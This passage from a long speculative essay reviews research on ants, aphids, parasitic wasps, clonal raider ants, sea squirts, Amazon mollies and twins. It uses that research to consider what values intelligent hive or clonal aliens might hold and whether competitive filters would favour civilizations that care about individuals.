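A thinking descendant of hive animals might not care what happened to any one nestmate as long as there were enough others. She might care about a nestmate only while the nestmate was useful, or she might care about every member of the colony, useful or not. A worker who had lost all her legs, for example, could live for years if somebody fed her. The indifferent descendant would take no interest in her. One who cared about usefulness might feed her while she could still teach the young. One who cared about every member would go on feeding her after that.

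Ants behave as though individual members make a difference. They carry individual wounded nestmates home, choose a treatment to suit the wound, and leave alone pupae that can fight off an infection. Termites came closest to indifference when they ate nestmates that had been injected with dead fungus, even though many of those nestmates would probably have lived.

Most of the other evidence is consistent with care that depends on a member's usefulness. Workers save nestmates that can return to raiding, rarely rescue those near the end of their lives, and kill queens that the colony does not need. Killing surplus queens is the hardest of these behaviors to reconcile with care for members as such, since nothing is wrong with the queens. One could argue that nestmates treat them as rivals to the reigning queen and no longer as members, but membership would then depend on having a suitable role.

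We cannot tell from the rescues, however, whether a descendant would care about every member or only about their work, because in living ants both kinds of care usually lead to the same action. Nearly every wounded Matabele ant that gets home goes back to work, and 21% of the ants on a raid have already lost part of a leg or an antenna, so a helper with either motive would save them. The ants leave the worst injured behind, but they could do this even if they cared about every member. Army medics who care about all their patients sometimes pass over those they cannot save, and an ant that recognizes need by a victim's response would miss the unresponsive ones whatever she felt.

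A better test would involve a permanently useless nestmate that did no harm to others and needed little food. The closest evidence is an 1882 observation by the naturalist John Lubbock, also recounted in *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, that crippled workers of one ant species could live safely in the nest. But crippled ants may still do some work inside the nest, and they would also survive if workers simply fed any ant with the colony's smell.

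Even a clear result would show how members behave, not what motivates them. Helping can evolve as long as it spreads the helper's genes on average, and an unconditional fondness for nestmates might be the simplest way to achieve that. Once the descendants were intelligent enough to work out who was useful, those who had inherited this fondness would still want to help an old or disabled member, while those who valued nestmates only for their usefulness might not.

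Neither attitude would necessarily protect outsiders. When the researchers in Ivory Coast put injured Matabele ants from other colonies in front of a returning column, the column always attacked them, even though it was carrying home nestmates with the same wounds. Even real concern for each member's welfare would stop at the colony's boundary, much as human sympathy often doesn't extend to the enemy in wartime.

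That boundary can include a very large group. The garden ant that kills its infected pupae lives in supercolonies, networks of nests that constantly exchange members and do not defend territory against one another. *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* also mentions *Formica* workers that seemed willing to help any trapped ant of their own species. A thinking hive species might therefore come to care about strangers by letting them join the colony, without deciding that outsiders matter.

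## What clonal organisms show about copies and cooperation

Members of a hive are relatives whose genes partly differ, but clones are genetic copies. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts that clones should readily give up food, offspring and even their lives for one another.

*Clonal mixing in the soldier-producing aphid Pemphigus spyrothecae* (Johnson, Whitfield and colleagues, 2002) names only three groups of clonal animals in which biologists have found helper castes: colonial invertebrates, certain parasitic wasps, and aphids. Only about 60 of some 4,400 aphid species have soldiers. But *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* estimates that social life evolved at least 17 times in aphids, more than in ants, termites, wasps and bees put together. Being copies seems to make helping easy to evolve, but the animals also need something worth defending.

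### Aphids at home and abroad

A single female of the aphid *Pemphigus spyrothecae* founds a colony inside a gall, a hollow swelling she causes to form on a poplar's leaf stalk, and fills it with copies of herself. Between a quarter and a half of these copies are soldiers, which attack predators and clear out waste. Soldiers stay in the first stage of growth about three times as long as other young, and most of them probably die in the gall without reproducing.

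The prediction holds inside the gall, but a soldier's sacrifice is less selfless than it sounds, because the breeders have the same genes. The clone is dividing its resources between defence and reproduction, much as a body does when it grows both teeth and ovaries.

Aphids from other clones sometimes move into a gall. Johnson and colleagues put sticky traps around galls near Cambridge and estimated that immigrants made up less than 1% of the aphids inside. When they tested the genes of 277 aphids from 13 other galls, an average of 10.4% did not match the founder, and in one gall the figure was 59%. Some intruders had probably bred after they arrived. In 2001 Patrick Abbot and colleagues reported much more mixing in a related North American species. On average, 41% of the aphids in seven galls were unrelated to the founder, and these intruders held back from defending the gall and grew up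 faster. As kinship theory predicts, aphids that would defend their own clone behave selfishly in another clone's gall.

It is less clear how an intruder could tell that it is in another clone's gall. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* reports very little evidence that aphids can tell members of their own clone from others. *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* describes an exception in the pea aphid, which has no soldiers. An intruder might not need to recognize other aphids, because walking into an unfamiliar gall would be a sufficient cue. A thinking descendant with this rule might feel a duty to its neighbours only while it was at home, regardless of who they were.

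### Wasps that multiply inside a caterpillar

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs inside moth eggs. As the caterpillar grows, one wasp egg divides into more than 2,000 genetically identical individuals, according to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*. Most become larvae that mature into adults. The rest become soldiers, which have large jaws and never reproduce. They protect their identical siblings by attacking competitors in the same caterpillar.

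Soldiers also meet relatives that are not copies of them, because a caterpillar often contains a brother clone and a sister clone from two eggs. *Aggression by polyembryonic wasp soldiers correlates with kinship but not resource competition* (Giron, Dunn and colleagues, 2004) reports that soldiers were less aggressive towards more closely related competitors, and that food scarcity made no difference. This looked like clear support for kinship theory, since crowding can in principle cancel the advantage of sparing relatives.

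Ten years later, *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (Dunn, Dunn and colleagues, 2014), which involved three of the same researchers, reported the opposite result. The team put a soldier in a dish with embryonic tissue from a brood of the other sex and watched for an hour. In 244 trials, soldiers of both sexes were more likely to bite the tissue of closer relatives. The experiment used large, late-emerging soldiers, which may specialize in fighting other species and may be poor at judging their own species. So it is uncertain whether soldiers adjust their attacks to the degree of kinship, but this doesn't affect the evidence that they serve their own clone.

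In mixed broods the sisters kill nearly all their brothers. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* calculates that the best proportion of males to kill is about 94–98%, and argues that the killing benefits the dead males' clone as well as the killers. The wasps mate largely within the brood, and a few males can fertilize all the females. Extra males would eat food that could have produced more females for the surviving males, their genetic copies, to mate with. These wasps are the nearest real counterpart to Darwin's hive-bees, except that the brothers have a genetic interest in most of them dying.

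### Ants that execute their copies

Clonal raider ant colonies have no queen. Every ant is a worker that can lay eggs without mating, and the average relatedness between nestmates is 0.99. Yet Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013), in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, found that the ants police reproduction by killing nestmates that are fertile at the wrong time. Differences in relatedness may partly explain policing among honeybees, but they cannot explain it among raider ants.

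A colony alternates between 18 days in the nest laying eggs and 16 days raiding other ants' nests to feed its larvae. The larvae keep the workers' ovaries inactive. In experiments, removing the larvae activated the ovaries, and adding larvae shut them down again. A few ants stay fertile even when there are larvae to feed. Their nestmates drag them out of the nest. Several at a time hold each one down by her legs, and they bite and sting her for hours or even days, often until she dies.

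Of 201 victims, 92.5% belonged to a more fertile type that makes up only about 5% of a colony. About 85% of the attacks the researchers could date happened during the foraging phase. In eight colonies, victims and attackers were identical at every genetic marker tested. Two other colonies contained two very slightly different genotypes, and the attackers did not single out either. Teseo and colleagues estimate that attacks affect between 0.09% and 0.9% of the ants. That is too many for new mutations to explain, so the fault probably arises in how some ants develop.

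The killing is consistent with Hamilton's rule. An ant that lays out of phase threatens to disrupt the cycle the whole colony depends on, and if she would harm the colony more than her death would, selection favours killing her. Commenting on the finding in *Social Evolution*, Oldroyd (2013) pointed to the role of colony economics in policing. *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* had already reported that policing made groups more efficient in another clonal species, although biologists later found that colonies of that species often contain several clones.

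In Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows* (2013), Daniel Kronauer, one of the researchers, compares the executions to an immune system removing cancer cells. The comparison suggests that a copy might have little protection. A thinking descendant of these ants might feel about an execution roughly as a person feels about having a suspicious mole removed. Unlike a mole, though, the ant might have a point of view. She also doesn't seem to volunteer, since her nestmates have to hold her down.

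### Sea squirts that fuse

*Botryllus schlosseri*, a small sea squirt, grows by budding on underwater surfaces. Its buds are copies, each with its own heart and gut, and they share one network of blood vessels. Each colony carries two versions of a highly variable gene. When two colonies touch, they join their vessels if they have at least one version in common, and otherwise reject each other. When two parents carry four different versions between them, three in four pairs of their offspring can fuse, but unrelated colonies rarely share a version.

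After fusion, the stem cells that make eggs and sperm travel through the shared blood and compete for places in the new buds. Fentress and De Tomaso (2023), in *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*, report that in 15% of the compatible pairs they tested, one colony's cells took over all the testes of both. The winners' cells moved faster and in larger clusters. A takeover can last for years, even if researchers cut the colonies apart, and the losing colony keeps feeding bodies that produce the other colony's young. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* describes a stranger outcome, in which one partner absorbs the other's body, but the absorbed animal's germ cells survive and take over the surviving partner's gonads.

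This is consistent with the prediction about copies, because the competing cells come from relatives rather than copies. Within a colony, the buds cooperate so closely that it is hard to say whether they are many animals or one. The fusion gene helps preserve this cooperation by excluding most strangers. *Nonclonal coloniality* describes similar recognition systems in other animals that live fixed to one spot, and explains them as a way to stop different genetic lineages from competing inside one colony.

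### A fish that can tell clones apart

The Amazon molly is an all-female freshwater fish of Texas and Mexico. It arose about 120,000 generations ago when two related species interbred. Mothers normally bear exact copies of themselves. Several clones may live in the same water, and people cannot tell them apart by eye.

The clonal fish *Poecilia formosa* can tell members of its own clone from members of other clones. In *Kin Recognition in a Clonal Fish, Poecilia formosa*, Makowicz, Tiedemann and colleagues (2016) placed a female between two others, one from her own clone and one from a different clone, and recorded where she spent her time. Females from six of the seven lineages preferred their own clone. They did so even when they had never met the other fish, though they preferred familiar copies more strongly. They could recognize their own clone by sight alone in clear water, and by smell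 alone in both clear and murky water.

Mollies were also more aggressive towards fish of other clones. When tested with one fish at a time, they bit outsiders more often than copies. When tested with one of each together, they spent more time attacking the outsider, but the difference in bites was no longer significant. The prediction therefore holds in a mild form, since mollies keep company with their copies and fight them less. Nobody has tested whether a molly would give up food or its life for a copy. Unlike the aphids in a gall, mollies have no shared home that would make a large sacrifice worthwhile.

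### Identical twins

Identical twins are human clones, and psychologists have compared how they treat each other with how fraternal twins do. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player who cares only about his own points should always defect. The table shows what each choice is worth to a player who also counts some of his partner's points as his own.

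| Weight on the partner's points | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stranger) | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| 1/2 (full sibling) | 4.5 / 5 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| 1 (copy) | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a full sibling is still slightly tempted to exploit a cooperative partner. A player who valued a copy's points exactly as much as their own would always cooperate. Segal and Hershberger found that identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and were better at sustaining cooperation, as kinship theory predicts.

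In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) had 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of children in Singapore pull on an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns at winning, the fraternal pairs competed more, as expected. But when every success rewarded both children, the identical pairs were markedly more competitive, because they quarrelled over who got which end of the apparatus. Loh and Elliott suggest that identical twins quarrel more because neither is securely dominant.

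Even a consistent difference would be hard to attribute to shared genes themselves. Identical twins resemble each other in ability and temperament, so each can predict the other's choice more easily, and they also tend to be closer, which is why Segal and Hershberger examined similarity in IQ and social closeness. Humans have also had little opportunity to evolve a special instinct for copies, since only about one birth in 250 produces identical twins. The cues that Lieberman and her colleagues identified, such as years spent in the same home, are the same for both kinds of twin. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a species whose ancestors had lived among copies for millions of years.

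### What would lose its basis without sex

No clonal animal thinks about morality, so everything that follows about the values of a sexless species is deduction. It also applies only to lineages that have given up mating altogether, and many clonal animals still mate. An Amazon molly needs sperm from a male of a related species to start her eggs developing, although her offspring normally inherit none of his genes. *Do Females in a Unisexual-Bisexual Species Complex Differ in Their Behavioral Syndromes* notes that Amazon mollies are more aggressive in a mating context than females of one of those related species, perhaps because aggression wins them more matings. Many aphids return to sex in autumn. Dagg points out in *Genetic conflict within aphid clones* that males from a single clone can then carry different X chromosomes, so their relatedness to each other may be below 1.

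Romantic love would lose most of its basis if no one mated. Human pair bonds probably evolved because partners who stayed together raised more surviving children. An animal that conceives alone gains no offspring by being attracted to anyone. If its young needed two adults to feed them, selection could still favour lasting partnerships, most likely between copies, but there would be no reason for these to involve desire, and they might resemble two sisters sharing a house.

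Sexual jealousy would disappear for a similar reason, since no affair could produce a child in a sexless species. The danger of raising someone else's young could remain, as it does for the losing sea squirts. Members of such a species might then suspect strangers who stay near the nursery, as humans suspect a spouse's friends.

Sexual modesty is harder to explain even in humans. If rules about covering the body and having sex in private exist mainly to limit rivalry over mates, a sexless species would have no use for them. Its members might still consider eating in public or showing a wound indecent, but those rules would have other causes.

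Courtship display would also disappear, and it may have shaped human culture more than modesty has. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that human intelligence evolved largely by sexual selection, and Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* applies his theory to extraterrestrials. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow makes a similar argument in a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *adapted aliens* (2014). If aliens owe their intelligence partly to mate choice, he writes, they may try to impress us with art or needlessly elaborate tools, and would probably recognize our art as art. Aliens without mate choice would have one less reason to make art, but they could still make it for other reasons, as people do when they sing to calm babies or carve statues to frighten enemies.

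### Parents and children who agree

In 1974 Robert Trivers showed that sexual reproduction puts parents at odds with their children. Suppose another month of nursing would benefit a child by *B* and reduce the mother's future reproduction by *C*. She is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her continuing as long as *B* is greater than *C*. The child has a relatedness of 1 to itself but only 1/2 to a future full sibling, so it should want milk as long as *B* is greater than *C*/2. When *B* is between *C*/2 and *C*, the child should want to keep nursing after the mother wants to stop. If the future siblings will have a different father, the child should want to continue until *B* falls to *C*/4.

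If mother and child are copies, the conflict disappears. The mother's relatedness to each child is 1, and so is the child's relatedness to its siblings, so both should want to stop when *B* falls to *C*. A clonal infant would still cry when hungry, because its mother can't otherwise know, but selection would not favour exaggerating.

Trivers applied the same reasoning to moral education. A human parent should want a child to help a sibling whenever the sibling gains more than the child loses, while the child should want to help only if the sibling gains more than twice as much. On this view, parents who teach sharing are partly pressing their children to be less selfish than selection made them, and some of what children feel about it is justified suspicion. Clonal parents would have no such lesson to teach. This suggests that their species might have little idea of generosity as admirable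 and difficult, and perhaps little idea of rebelling against one's elders.

### Signals that need no mates

Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, give reasons to expect much less change. They think most intelligent aliens will descend from social animals that reproduce sexually, so a sexless species would be rare. They also argue that evolution tends to reuse old mental machinery for new purposes. Animals first evolve ways to search for food, then use similar rules to search for mates and friends, and eventually for ideas. For instance, a forager should leave a berry patch when it yields less than she could expect elsewhere, allowing for the journey, and people searching online leave a group of web pages in much the same way.

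Todd and Miller expect search, aversion and signalling to be widespread among intelligent species, and they extend their argument to minds distributed across a colony. Much of this would persist in a species that lost sexual reproduction, because animals also signal to deter predators and intimidate rivals, and a clonal animal still has to choose where to feed and whom to join. Copies may even signal to one another, since two copies with identical interests may still need to find out which is hungrier. Horned aphids duel with their heads over feeding sites, and relatedness affects neither whom they challenge nor who wins. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* suggests that the duels are cooperative.

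So a clonal species could have persuasion, reputation and perhaps fashion. Todd and Miller's argument is less useful for predicting what members of such a species would care about, because a parent looking for a lost child and a soldier looking for an enemy can use the same search rule. Their expectation that most intelligent aliens will be sexual is also partly an extrapolation from the one technological species we know.

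### What clones might value instead

Loyalty to a lineage is the most natural replacement for family feeling, though this too is a deduction. Human concern tends to fade gradually from children to cousins to strangers. In a clonal population, relatedness drops from 1 to about 0 with almost nothing in between, so concern might drop just as sharply. Amazon mollies fit this idea, because the strength of their preference for their own clone did not depend on how genetically different the other clone was. Barkow expects aliens whose ancestors fought in groups to be ethnocentric, and competing clones might be an extreme case. They could still trade honestly with other lineages, because returning favours doesn't depend on kinship.

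Clones that had evolved to sacrifice one life to save two might also be less attached to their own survival, and might find human fear of death excessive. But this inference is based only on genes, and clones that could think would differ in their memories, skills and friendships. Identical twins know that they are two people. If an engineer died, what she had learned would be lost. A clonal species might value individuals for their experiences, since nothing else would distinguish them.

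A third deduction is that a thinking clonal species might be suspicious of mutants. Conflict inside a clone starts mainly through new mutations, so selection could favour watching for members that behave or smell unlike the rest. The raider ants kill nestmates with an unusual chemical signature, though the victims are probably not mutants. *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013) attributes the killings to the victims' faulty physiology. A thinking species with this habit might treat illness, disability or dissent as a kind of treason, and its gentlest members might be appalled.

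Such a species would also have trouble adapting. Suppose one animal has a mutation that protects it from a disease and another has one that improves its digestion. In a sexual species, their descendants can mate and produce young with both. In a clonal species, a single lineage has to acquire the two mutations one after the other. Harmful mutations also accumulate, because offspring can't get a sound version of a gene from a second parent. *Xenology*, an early survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, argues for this reason that asexual reproduction cannot match sex in evolving complexity. The argument is standard, but LeVay's *Why Have Sex?* (2023) still calls the reason for sex one of science's trickier questions. Amazon mollies have also lasted 120,000 generations, perhaps helped by genes they occasionally acquire from males. A lineage that killed its mutants would adapt more slowly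 still, because it would kill the few with beneficial mutations along with the cheats.

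## Could hive or clonal lineages build a civilization?

A hive morality may be easy to imagine but never occur. If only creatures much like social mammals can develop language and technology, then every civilization has ancestors that looked after helpless young and knew one another as individuals, and bees that kill their brothers out of duty exist only in thought experiments. If hive or clonal lineages can also develop language and technology, anyone predicting the values of an unknown civilization has to consider that it might descend from one.

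### One route or many

In the same lecture in which he spoke as a termite, Wilson raised the possibility that there is only one route to a society based on culture. He very much doubted it, but thought the idea worth exploring. A species might need to communicate mainly by sight and sound, have a body large enough for a brain of at least ten billion neurons, and live in a mammalian kind of society, unlike those of insects or corals. There might be other requirements that biologists understand less well. If there were only one route, all civilizations would be roughly human-like, and studying real species might yield ethical premises that hold for all of them. Otherwise, each species would have its own inborn ethics.

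He did not defend the items on his list individually. The case for sight and sound is presumably that a speaker can produce a rapid string of distinct sounds, whereas scents linger and mix. But his termites write in scent, and lingering would be an advantage in writing.

The requirement of a mammalian society matters most for values, and it is the hardest to defend. Naked mole-rats live in hive-like colonies with a single breeding female, yet they nurse their young, chirp in local dialects and can live for decades. Their brains are tiny, but having a single breeding female does not obviously prevent a species from evolving larger brains. Showing that insects could never build a civilization would therefore not show that hives couldn't.

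### The case against insects

A honeybee's brain has roughly a million neurons, about one ten-thousandth of Wilson's minimum. A swarm of 10,000 bees has about ten billion in total, but the bees exchange only occasional signals, while a neuron in a human brain has thousands of connections to others. Insects would also find it hard to grow much larger, because the tubes that carry air straight to their tissues work poorly in a big body. These limits come from insect anatomy and might not apply to social animals on another planet, which could have lungs.

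Small brains can also do more than their size suggests. A honeybee that has found food performs a waggle dance, in which she runs forward shaking her abdomen, circles back and repeats the run. The run's angle gives the direction of the food, and its duration gives the distance. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* notes that the dance draws on at least five sensory systems, yet researchers found no dance-specific connections when they compared the brains of workers with those of queens, drones and species that don't dance. Small changes to existing wiring may have been enough to produce the dance. But it can report only places, which makes it far more limited than a language.

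Rigid castes are another obstacle. A termite soldier that cannot feed itself could not switch to other work, and a civilization needs new occupations much faster than evolution can produce new bodies. Honeybee workers are more flexible. They usually nurse larvae when young and forage later, and some foragers return to nursing if the colony loses its nurses. A species with one adaptable worker caste would have less trouble than one with many specialized castes.

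The apparent lack of social learning used to be the most serious obstacle, because culture accumulates only if animals learn from one another. Biologists long thought that social insects' behaviour was largely innate. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) gave colonies a box that bees could open in either of two ways. In some colonies, they trained one bee to use one of the ways. The other bees learned her method and mostly kept to it even after discovering the alternative. In colonies without a trained bee, some bees opened the box by themselves, but they were much less proficient.

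Bees could open that box unaided, so the experiment didn't show that they could learn something they couldn't invent alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) used a harder box. A bee had to move one part, for no reward, before she could move the part that covered the sugar. No bee solved it alone. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step, but about a third of the untrained bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

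Honeybees also learn part of their dance. In 2023 Shihao Dong and colleagues reported that bees that had never followed an experienced dancer made more errors in their first dances. These bees got better at indicating direction with practice, but they misreported distance for the rest of their lives.

The neuroscientist Martin Giurfa had already urged caution about such results in *Social Learning in Insects* (2012), arguing that the important question is how insects achieve their feats, and whether simple associations can explain them. A bee that has often found sugar near other bees may be drawn to whatever another bee is touching. Two associations in a row might even explain the bees' success with the harder box. Still, a simple mechanism can pass on a habit that no single bee would have invented. The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody has seen bees build one invention on another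 over many generations. Bumblebee colonies usually last less than a year, so a new habit has little time to improve.

Ants and termites have lived in colonies for more than 100 million years without producing a civilization. This is some evidence that hive lineages are unlikely to build one, but thousands of mammal species have not produced one either.

### How a swarm chooses a home

If single insects are too limited, perhaps a colony could do the thinking. The best evidence that a group of insects can do some of a brain's work comes from honeybees looking for a home. The biologists Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher and the engineer Kevin Passino described this search in American Scientist in 2006.

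In late spring the queen and about half the workers leave the hive and cluster on a branch. A few hundred scouts search for holes in trees, while the rest save their energy. A scout that finds a suitable hole returns and dances for it. She may perform 100 or more circuits of the dance after her first visit to an excellent site, but only about a dozen after a mediocre one. Scouts that follow her dance inspect the site themselves and dance for it only if they find it good enough.

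Each time a scout returns, she performs about 15 fewer circuits than before. A scout that starts with 90 performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one that starts with 30 performs only 45, so a threefold lead in the first dance becomes a sevenfold lead overall. More generally, a first dance of *N* circuits leads to a total of about *N*(*N* + 15)/30, so the ratio between two scouts' totals is always larger than the ratio between their first dances. The recruits then recruit others, which widens the gap further. Early supporters of a poor site also soon stop advertising it because of this decline.

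Scouts also interfere with their rivals. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, put out two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour. Scouts head-butted dancers while buzzing briefly, and dancers that received enough of these signals stopped dancing. While the swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts marked at the other box and 24 from scouts marked at their own. In a mathematical model, this inhibition kept a swarm from getting stuck between two equally good sites.

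The choice ends when about 15 scouts are at one site at once. They return to the swarm and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. To test whether the number of scouts was the trigger, the researchers put five good boxes side by side, which spread the scouts out. Swarms then took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 with only one box.

Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, tested how well swarms choose. On a nearly treeless island off Maine, they offered each of five swarms one roomy box and four cramped but acceptable ones. Four swarms chose the roomy box, although scouts never found it first. Swarms choosing at random would do at least that well less than 1% of the time.

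*Collective decisions and cognition in bees* (1999) attributes a swarm's choice of nest site to the way scouts interact, without any bee having to compare sites directly. Brains seem to make some choices similarly, with groups of neurons gathering evidence for different options and inhibiting one another until one group reaches a threshold. Passino, Seeley and Visscher (2008), in *Swarm cognition in honey bees*, list other similarities between swarms and brains, including parallel processing and a memory spread over many units.

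This is good evidence that separate animals can jointly carry out a process once known mainly from brains, but weak evidence that a colony could invent anything. Natural selection has adapted honeybee swarms to solve one recurring problem, and a swarm cannot decide to work on another.

### A colony that remembers

In *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?* (2015), the science writer Michael Chorost considers colonies of insects whose individual brains are too small for serious thought. He thinks a lack of memory keeps such colonies from becoming intelligent. To use language, which combines a limited stock of elements into unlimited statements, a colony would have to store many words and keep track of conversations. Ants can mark the way to food with scent, but the trail evaporates once they stop renewing it. Chorost first concluded that physically separate insects could not store large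 amounts of information in a form that is both lasting and easy to change.

He then looked for members of a colony that stay in one place, and found the larvae. In some species, larvae digest food that adults cannot. Suppose their feet and antennae grew through the wax walls between their cells and touched. Larvae that exchanged chemical signals about what the colony needed might produce better food, so selection could favour more connections. Over many generations, the larvae that served as the colony's shared stomach might also become its brain, with each larva acting as a large neuron.

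Chorost also describes a place where the benefits of memory might outweigh its drawbacks. It is an imagined version of the planet GJ 832 c, with strong gravity and a narrow temperate zone between extreme heat and cold. Colonies in different zones could trade water for nectar or fungus, and those that remembered who had traded what, and for how much, would do better. Their trading signals might grow into a language. He presents this as possible, without claiming that it is likely.

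One difficulty is that larvae grow up. A honeybee larva stops feeding after about six days, and a memory stored in its connections would disappear when it changed into an adult. The colony would need larvae that never matured. Aphid soldiers are a partial precedent, since they spend much longer than their sisters in the first stage of growth.

Chorost's colonies would find honesty useful mainly in dealing with one another. They might keep exact accounts with their neighbours for centuries and still value each worker only for its usefulness.

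### What should hold on any planet

Evolutionary theory supports a few predictions that don't depend on Earth's chemistry. Natural selection occurs wherever living things vary, pass on their differences, and reproduce more or less successfully because of them. Biologists know of no other process that could produce something as complex as an eye without a designer.

On Earth, the largest increases in complexity came from major transitions, in which things that had reproduced independently became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, single cells into animals, and some insects into colonies. Each transition required the parts' evolutionary interests to match almost perfectly. In animals they match because the body grows from one cell, and in hives they probably came to match because a single faithful pair founded the colony. Complex aliens should therefore consist of smaller units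 that once lived separately, and have something that limits conflict between those units. Some aliens might even form societies whose members are themselves societies.

This theory gives no reason to exclude hives, since they are one of its standard examples, but it may imply that intelligent hives are less likely. Arik Kershenbaum, a zoologist who studies communication in wolves and dolphins, said in Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021) that human-like intelligence probably has a lot to do with managing relationships, remembering favours and planning alliances. Workers whose interests already match have less need to do these things. The pressure towards intelligence might have to come from dealings between colonies, as it does in Chorost's story, or from within a hive that never completed the transition and still had members competing to breed.

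Kershenbaum's main argument is that unrelated lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions because few solutions work. Flight evolved four times on Earth, always with wings. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), he applies the same reasoning to social life, arguing that animals anywhere will cooperate when both sides benefit, and that anyone building a radio telescope has to share so many ideas with others that they need a language. He is less sure about kinship, because alien heredity may work quite differently. According to Cataneo's *A Zoologist Imagines What Alien Life Might Look Like* (2021), Kershenbaum thinks kin selection will produce at least some cooperation wherever relatedness exists.

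He also expects intelligent aliens to have families and pets, and to care for their children and relatives. Much of this would fit a hive, since ants rear their young, help their relatives and tend aphids for their sugary waste. So even if he is right that aliens will look after others, they may not care about them as individuals.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* (2021) that Kershenbaum stops too early, because any aliens humans meet will probably have spent millions of years redesigning themselves and may have lost their evolved habits long ago. Kershenbaum replied that they did not disagree much, since he had confined what follows biology to a single chapter. Hanson's point also limits the continuity assumption. A species that can rewrite its instincts would presumably be guided at first by its inherited values, but its later choices could take it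 far from them.

Clonal lineages face a separate problem. Kershenbaum suggests that complex life may need some way of shuffling inherited information, though he leaves open whether aliens have sex. A lineage could evolve a large brain while it still reproduced sexually and become clonal later, much as the clonal Amazon molly arose from two sexual species. But its members would start with the instincts of their sexual ancestors. A lineage that had been clonal long enough to develop stranger, clonal values would be harder to explain, because it would have had to evolve intelligence without that shuffling.

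### Do competitive filters select for kindness?

Some longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, argued in 2025 that civilizations able to spread through space probably have similar founders. In their view, these founders have won a series of contests in which the leader takes nearly everything. The fastest-developing kind of life gets a head start, and so do the planets that suit it. On each planet, one species develops technology first. Within that species, the advantage goes to regions with plentiful food and energy, then to states that encourage science and trade, then to the companies that develop advanced AI, and finally to the few people who control them. Wars, ruined climates and stagnation eliminate other candidates.

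They add that every civilization faces some of the same economic problems. It must stop members from enjoying shared benefits without contributing, and it must be able to trust those who do work on its behalf. On this view, founders would be more alike than the enormous range of conceivable minds suggests, though not necessarily identical.

They propose from this that a human future in space would be about as valuable, on average, as an alien one using the same resources. They also estimate that other civilizations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources humans would have used. That estimate relies on a disputed decision theory in which a person's choice counts as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere choose. If both claims are right, preventing human extinction matters less than people with this outlook usually think, and ensuring that a surviving civilization has good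 values matters relatively more.

For individual welfare, it matters most whether the contests favour creatures that care about one another or only creatures that coordinate well. A filter changes how common a trait is only if the trait affects the chance of getting through. Suppose half of all language-using species care about individuals. If caring doubles a species' chance of passing each filter, two-thirds of the survivors will care after one filter and eight-ninths after three. If caring makes no difference, the share stays at one-half.

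Most of the proposed filters seem to be of the second sort. Honeybees already destroy eggs laid by workers, which prevents nestmates from exploiting the colony. Their scouts report on nest sites accurately enough for the swarm to rely on them, and other scouts check the reports. Trade rewards those who keep bargains, whether out of sympathy or prudence. A hive with these habits and enough intelligence could do well in all of these contests without anyone caring how a particular worker's life went.

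Two of the filters might favour concern for individuals. If science advances faster where people may disagree and keep what they earn, states that grant personal rights could outcompete those that don't. But the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space while allowing its citizens little political freedom, and a colony's scouts can judge independently without having rights. War might also eliminate species that care little about its victims. However, fear of retaliation could prevent the same wars even among species that lack this concern, and a planet covered by one peaceful supercolony might have no wars at all.

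The argument from filters gives some reason to expect successful civilizations to be organized, inventive and fairly honest, but much less reason to expect them to be kind. The value of their futures may depend mostly on their kindness. Proponents of the argument answer that nobody can predict how the founders' character will affect a civilization millions of years later, so we should treat human and alien futures as equally promising until we learn more. But ignorance about the later stages doesn't make the starting points equal, because we know that many humans care about individuals and don't know whether any aliens do.

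Some readers of the argument thought the subject too speculative to guide action. One, an astrobiologist, objected that we know so little about the origins of life and sentience that putting a number on the question does not make the answer more certain. Another replied that deep uncertainty doesn't let us count the effect on aliens as zero either, and that it might mean we cannot tell whether preventing extinction does more good than harm. A third pointed out that people can influence what humans do in the future but not what aliens do.

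The astrobiologist's objection is a convincing reason not to move money away from preventing pandemics or nuclear war based on guesses about alien founders. Those disasters would also kill people now alive, which is reason enough to prevent them. But the reply is a fair warning to anyone who justifies the same work entirely by its effects millions of years from now, because they are already guessing who would use the resources if humans did not.

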